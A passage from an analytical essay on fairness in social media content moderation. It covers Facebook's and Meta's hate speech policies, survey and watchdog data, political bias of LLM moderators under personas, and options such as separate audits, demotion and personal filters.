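|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every attack | 70 (7%) | 30 (3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Equal removal at 3% | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Equal removal at 5% | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal removal at 7% | 70 | 70 | 0 | 40 |

Full enforcement satisfies separation but not independence. Removing 3 percent of each side's posts leaves 40 attacks online, all from side A. Removing 7 percent takes down every attack, but also 40 of side B's acceptable posts. Any equal rate between 3 and 7 percent produces 40 mistakes in total, and rates outside that range produce more. Those 40 mistakes are 2 percent of the 2,000 posts, which is the loss of accuracy that Kamiran and Calders's proof predicts for closing a four-point gap.

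Side A still has 930 posts online under full enforcement, so it can argue its position on the group using different words. That is a good reply if the rule forbids a way of speaking, such as slurs, but a poor one if the rule forbids the position itself.

The size of the conflict also depends on what counts as an attack. Suppose 30 of side A's 70 posts say that the group's members are mentally ill, and the platform reclassifies this claim as opinion. Full enforcement now removes 4 percent of A's posts and 3 percent of B's. The gap has shrunk from four points to one, but 30 posts that the platform used to treat as attacks are back online. Facebook, now Meta, has had to decide both how hard to look for attacks on different groups and which statements to count as attacks.

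### Facebook's ranking of hate speech by harm

In 2019, Facebook's researchers asked thousands of users to rank abusive posts. Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), a summary of a Washington Post report from that November, says that respondents, even white conservatives, consistently found posts aimed at minorities the most harmful. But Facebook's software detected comments denigrating white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group.

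The researchers proposed that the software focus on the "worst of the worst" and automatically delete hate speech against Black, Jewish, LGBTQ, Muslim and multiracial people. Joel Kaplan, whose policy team also took part in the dispute over misinformation models, reviewed the plan with other leaders in February 2020, and they rejected its most substantial parts.

One of their objections was that the plan protected too few groups. Writing for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, Beecham and Carter (2021) note in *Four times Facebook ignored its own research showing its platforms spread hate* that the plan would not have allowed automatic deletion of attacks on women or Mexicans. The other objection concerned viewpoints. Business Insider reported that a document prepared for Kaplan warned that conservative partners might object because they saw hate towards transgender people as "an expression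 of opinion". A company spokesperson told the Post that Facebook had adopted parts of the plan, and that adopting all of it would have meant fewer automated removals of hate speech.

The objection about women and Mexicans is good by the researchers' own standards, since both are protected groups. The objection about opinion is weaker because Facebook already banned attacks on transgender people. The plan would have changed how the company enforced that rule, not which opinions the rule allowed.

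The proposal did not necessarily conflict with applying one standard to everyone, either. The formula that Bakalar and colleagues use sets a lower removal threshold where a missed violation does more harm. If attacks on one group do more harm than attacks on another, a platform can use different thresholds and still follow their principle. White conservatives agreed with the ranking, which is some evidence that it was not just a partisan preference. But the ranking alone is not enough to set the thresholds, because the formula needs the size of each harm as well as the order.

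Facebook later changed its priorities. Smith (2020), in *Facebook comments like ‘white men are stupid’ were algorithmically rated as bad*, reports from internal documents that "white people are stupid" had received the same score as an antisemitic or racist slur. The company then set its software to treat attacks on white people, men and Americans as "low-sensitivity", which led to about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Its written rule still counted these attacks as hate speech, but a post insulting men was therefore more likely to stay up than one insulting Muslims. An audit of the written rule alone would have missed this difference.

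According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because its earlier "race-blind" approach had led it to delete more posts by people of colour. This reason did not depend on how much the insults hurt white people.

### Three groups that report losing posts

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed people about posts and accounts that platforms had removed. Conservative, transgender and Black participants all reported more removals than other people did, but the kinds of content removed differed between the groups.

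Conservatives' removed posts included misinformation, hate speech, claims about Covid and other material that was offensive or that a platform considered offensive. Transgender participants often lost posts that followed the rules but that platforms had treated as adult content. They also lost posts about transgender or queer issues or criticising dominant groups such as men or white people. Black participants often lost posts about racism and racial justice. Haimson and colleagues concluded that conservatives' removals often followed the platforms' rules, while the other two groups often lost posts that complied with the rules or fell into a grey area.

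Someone who wants to protect legally protected groups would start with the transgender and Black users, because platforms were silencing people the rules should protect. They would see many of the removals conservatives experienced as protecting those groups. Someone who wants removals to fall equally on all groups would have to explain or close all three gaps, including the one for conservatives.

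A platform that applies one rule to everyone would restore any removed post that followed the rule. Based on these findings, this would mostly help transgender and Black users. It would not help someone who had insulted men if the platform bans insults based on sex. A person who thinks each community should set its own standard might allow that insult in a transgender support group and remove it elsewhere.

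The survey relies on participants' own accounts of what platforms removed. Participants may not know why a platform acted, and they may tend to describe their own posts favorably. These problems affect all three groups, so they are a reason to check the removed posts rather than to dismiss one group's complaint. The contrast also depends on the platforms' definitions of misinformation and hate speech, which many conservatives dispute.

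### Meta's new rules in 2025

In January 2025 Meta changed what its hateful conduct rule forbade and how actively it looked for violations. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) reports that users may now call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta justifies this in the rule by citing "political and religious discourse" about those subjects. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) gives other examples of permitted posts, including "Mexican immigrants are trash!" and "Black people are more violent than whites."

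Meta also stopped using its filters to search for every kind of violation and limited them to illegal content and severe violations. It would act on milder violations only after a user reported them.

According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), Meta said it made the changes because its systems made too many mistakes and it had suppressed posts many users would regard as acceptable political commentary. FIRE, an American free speech group, said the changes closely followed its own recommendations. Ten current and former employees told Platformer that they expected a substantial increase in harmful speech. One argued that the filters Meta was switching off had meaningfully slowed the spread of hate movements, and that degrading content can lead to violence even when it is legal.

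The argument about political commentary fits some of the newly permitted posts better than others. "Trans people are immoral", another of the leaked examples, states a religious judgement that many people hold, so banning it does restrict a viewpoint. It is much harder to name an opinion about immigration that requires calling immigrants trash. The exception for mental illness also covers only gender and sexual orientation, so it gives certain groups less protection because people argue about them, which is the opposite of what anti-discrimination law does.

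Most of the evidence about what happened after the change comes from groups that opposed it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, compared nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts. The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the table also gives rates.

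| | Before | After | Per 100,000 comments, before | Per 100,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 314 | about 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

Threats and hate quadrupled in number, but as a share of comments they rose by about two thirds. Bullying did not rise as a share. The counts matter to the lawmakers who received the comments, but the rates are better evidence about moderation, and even they may reflect other causes. Meta had begun recommending political posts again, which probably brought lawmakers a more hostile audience, and the period after the change was also the start of a new presidency. CCDH sorted the comments with language models, which it found to be about 79 percent accurate.

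The rise in threats can't come from the rewritten rule, because Meta never allowed death threats. Weaker enforcement is a more likely explanation. Meta's software automatically removed 35 million items in the first period and 17.2 million in the second. Lawmakers in both parties received more threats, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), so neither party gained from less moderation on this point.

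ADL (2025), a Jewish civil rights organisation, found nearly five times as much antisemitic harassment of Jewish members of Congress, but it too noted a sharp rise in the number of comments. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) reports, from a survey of 7,000 users, mainly women and LGBTQ people, that the change had driven vulnerable users to censor themselves. The survey was run by campaigners and has no comparison from before the change, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. But if the effect is real, it matters for viewpoints as well as for groups, because some views go unposted out of fear and removal rates don't count them.

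Meta responded to CCDH that its own data showed the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. Prevalence is the share of what users see that breaks the rules. If Meta permits a statement that it used to forbid, that statement no longer counts toward prevalence. In the earlier example, the platform that reclassified 30 posts as opinion could report a fall in attacks from 100 to 70 even if people wrote exactly the same posts. Prevalence can therefore stay stable under looser rules while the posts that critics worry about increase.

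The company also said it had cut its mistakes in half, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. This benefited the people whose posts stayed up. However, a platform that removes half as many posts will usually make about half as many wrongful removals, even if its judgement hasn't improved. If nine in ten of the automatic removals had been correct in both periods, wrongful ones would have fallen from 3.5 million to 1.7 million. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is better evidence of improved judgement. On Instagram it was above 87 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 92 percent by the middle of 2026.

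### Language models with and without political personas

Meta now gives much of this work to large language models, so any political leaning in a model could affect both groups and viewpoints. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, studied this by prompting six models to act as people with different politics. They had each model take a 62-question political test in the role of each of 200,000 invented people, then kept the 400 roles per model that gave extreme results. The models then judged the same posts in each of these roles.

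Giving the models a persona barely changed their overall accuracy. On 10,000 texts, some of which attacked groups such as Muslims, women or white people, the three text-only models scored between 77.4 and 80.8 percent without a persona and between 78.3 and 81.3 percent on average with one. But the kinds of mistake differed between personas. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, caught 83.5 percent of the hate when it played libertarian left-wingers and 73.8 percent when it played authoritarian right-wingers. Its accuracy was almost the same in both roles, at 77.9 and 78.9 percent, because the left-wing personas also flagged more harmless texts.

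The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that human annotators had labelled hateful. They compared left-wing and right-wing personas by odds ratio, which is the left-wing personas' odds of flagging a post divided by the right-wing personas' odds. The odds are the share of posts flagged divided by the share not flagged, and a ratio below 1 means that the right-wing personas flagged more. For attacks on right-wingers, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 63.1 percent of posts in left-wing roles (odds of 1.71) and 75.9 percent in right-wing roles (odds of 3.15), so the odds ratio is 0.54.

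| Group attacked | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The smallest model flagged more content in left-wing roles, regardless of the target. The two larger models became more sensitive to attacks on the side they were assigned. A platform could correct the smallest model's leaning by adjusting its threshold, but no single threshold would correct the leanings of the larger models.

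Three models from two companies are too few to establish that size causes the difference, and all three are old by the standards of 2026. Every post in this test was hateful, so the results don't show how often each persona would flag fair criticism of its own side.

A similar pattern can look like a remedy when it involves protected groups. Gajewska and colleagues had models play members of the attacked group and presented the extra sensitivity as a way to make detection fairer. Civelli and colleagues presented the political version as bias. Both experiments show that an assigned identity changes which attacks a model detects. A platform could use this effect by checking each post with personas from several sides and sending it to a human reviewer if any persona flagged it. It would first have to test how many harmless posts would be flagged.

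Platforms don't normally give moderation models extreme political personas, so tests without such personas are closer to ordinary use. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), four language models labelled comments on German parties' TikTok videos as anti-immigrant or not. They labelled 24.9 to 37.6 percent of comments as anti-immigrant under videos from the centre-right CDU/CSU, and 21.6 to 29.7 percent under videos from the AfD, which is further to the right and campaigns against immigration. Every model found a higher share for the CDU/CSU than for the AfD. Paid human workers who labelled 5,000 comments found shares between 19 and 26 percent for every party, and their share for the CDU/CSU was not higher than for the AfD.

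The paper suggests that CDU/CSU videos often concern migration and attract comments from both supporters and critics. If so, the models may have treated the subject as a sign of hostility, much as older classifiers did with identity words. Splitting the instruction into two narrower questions lowered the models' flagging rates by 7 to 10 percentage points for every party but left the order of the parties unchanged. The labels show which party posted the video, not the commenters' politics, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models treat each side's supporters.

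*Polarization by Default* found that models without personas also favoured left-leaning authors. In Wang and Song's tests, some models without personas missed attacks on women more often than other attacks, so ordinary models can be unfair to viewpoints or to protected groups.

Choosing another model may replace one leaning with another. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guardrails, which are models built to screen text for harm. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappas with them were only 0.34 and 0.30. The guardrails also differ in what they screen for. Qwen3Guard has a category for "Politically Sensitive Topics", which accounted for 22.8 percent of its flags on text that four older kinds of filter had passed. A platform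 that adopted this category would restrict political subjects, perhaps without having decided to.

Using a model with less safety training is not an easy way to get neutrality either. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* that such "uncensored" models identified hate speech with 64.1 percent accuracy, compared with 69.0 percent for ordinary models, and were less resistant to political personas.

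### Fewer wrongful removals and two separate audits

Protecting groups and treating viewpoints evenly don't always conflict. Suppose the classifier in the example with 1,000 posts a side also removes 3 percent of acceptable posts by mistake. Side A loses 28 of its 930 acceptable posts and side B loses 29 of its 970. If better training cuts this error rate to 1 percent, each side keeps about 19 more acceptable posts, and no additional attacks stay up.

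Moderation mistakes have affected both protected groups and contested opinions. A Meta spokesperson told Platformer that complaints about excessive removal came from across the political spectrum, including from people who had posted in support of Palestinians. For months, the company had also accidentally blocked teenagers from searching for LGBTQ content. The EFF referred to mistakes of this kind when it welcomed Meta's promise to make fewer, and said it hoped the lighter restrictions would apply uniformly and not only to contested American topics. Correcting errors about dialect and reclaimed slurs would also help both protected groups and contested opinions.

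The goals of protecting groups and balancing viewpoints conflict when a platform reduces mistaken removals only by removing less. More attacks then stay up and harm the people they target.

A platform can find out which of these is happening by auditing the two goals separately. A group audit would measure how many attacks on each protected group stay up, and how many acceptable posts by or about its members come down. A viewpoint audit would test whether changing a post's political side changes the decision, and would report each side's removal rate with the reasons for the removals. In the example with perfect enforcement, the group audit would find no attacks left up. The viewpoint audit would find a four-point gap in removal rates but the same decision for both posts in every matched pair, so the platform could show that the gap came from what people had written.

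The persona experiment is good evidence that averages can't replace such audits. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have passed a model whose treatment of attacks on right-wingers changed sharply with its persona. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) has the same limitation. It states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter. That could still be more than a hundred million mistakes, and the report doesn't break them down by group or viewpoint.

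Separate audits don't settle what to do when the goals really conflict. A company that finds that 40 attacks explain a political gap still has to choose between them. But it has to choose openly, and it can't present a failure on one audit as a success on the other.

### Demotion, labels and personal filters

Platforms can also demote a post, showing it to fewer people, instead of deleting it. Suppose every post in the example would normally get 100 views, and the platform cuts the views of each attack by 80 percent. Side A loses 5.6 percent of its views and side B loses 2.4 percent. The gap is 3.2 points, compared with four under removal, but people still see the attacks 2,000 times. Demotion therefore narrows the gap between the sides a little and weakens the protection a little, while the ratio between the two sides' losses stays the same.

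The main advantage of demoting posts instead of removing them is that a wrong decision harms the author less, so demotion suits borderline posts better than threats. It also treats attacks from either side alike, whereas removing 3 percent of each side's posts takes down all of side B's attacks and fewer than half of side A's. But authors may not notice that a platform has demoted their posts, so they can't easily appeal. Texas's HB 20 also counts reduced reach as a restriction, so demotion would not avoid a claim of viewpoint discrimination there.

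The best evidence on making offensive posts less visible comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of a platform before and after a policy change. Filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved, so a platform can use it to protect readers but should not expect it to make users more civil.

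Labels add information to a post without limiting its reach. They work best for false claims. Twitter's surveys found that people who saw a Community Note were less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. Results on other platforms are less clear. Beecham and Carter cite Media Matters research in which some posts with Facebook's election warnings received more engagement than others. This may be because Facebook labelled posts that were already spreading, so the finding doesn't show that the labels backfired. Labels are also of little use against an insult such as a slur, because it contains no false claim to correct and the person it attacks has still read it.

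Personal filters let each user decide what to hide. *Take the Power Back* (2026) proposes one for hate speech on Instagram that works on the user's own screen. In the example, neither side would lose any posts, and a member of the attacked group whose filter caught 80 percent of the attacks would see 20 instead of 100. This approach comes closest to satisfying both goals, because it protects one reader without removing posts for everyone else. It also lets members of the same group choose differently, since some may want to read attacks in order to answer them.

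But the filter protects only the person who uses it. If a post urges people to drive a family out of their home, hiding it from the family doesn't help them while the neighbours can still read it. Platforms therefore still need to remove threats and incitement, even if this affects one political side more than another. Filters also leave the people under attack to find the setting and choose how strict to make it. A platform could turn the filter on for everyone, but most users never change a default, and for them the effect would be much the same as demotion. The company would again be deciding which posts most people see, and would need to audit the filter for fairness to both groups and viewpoints.
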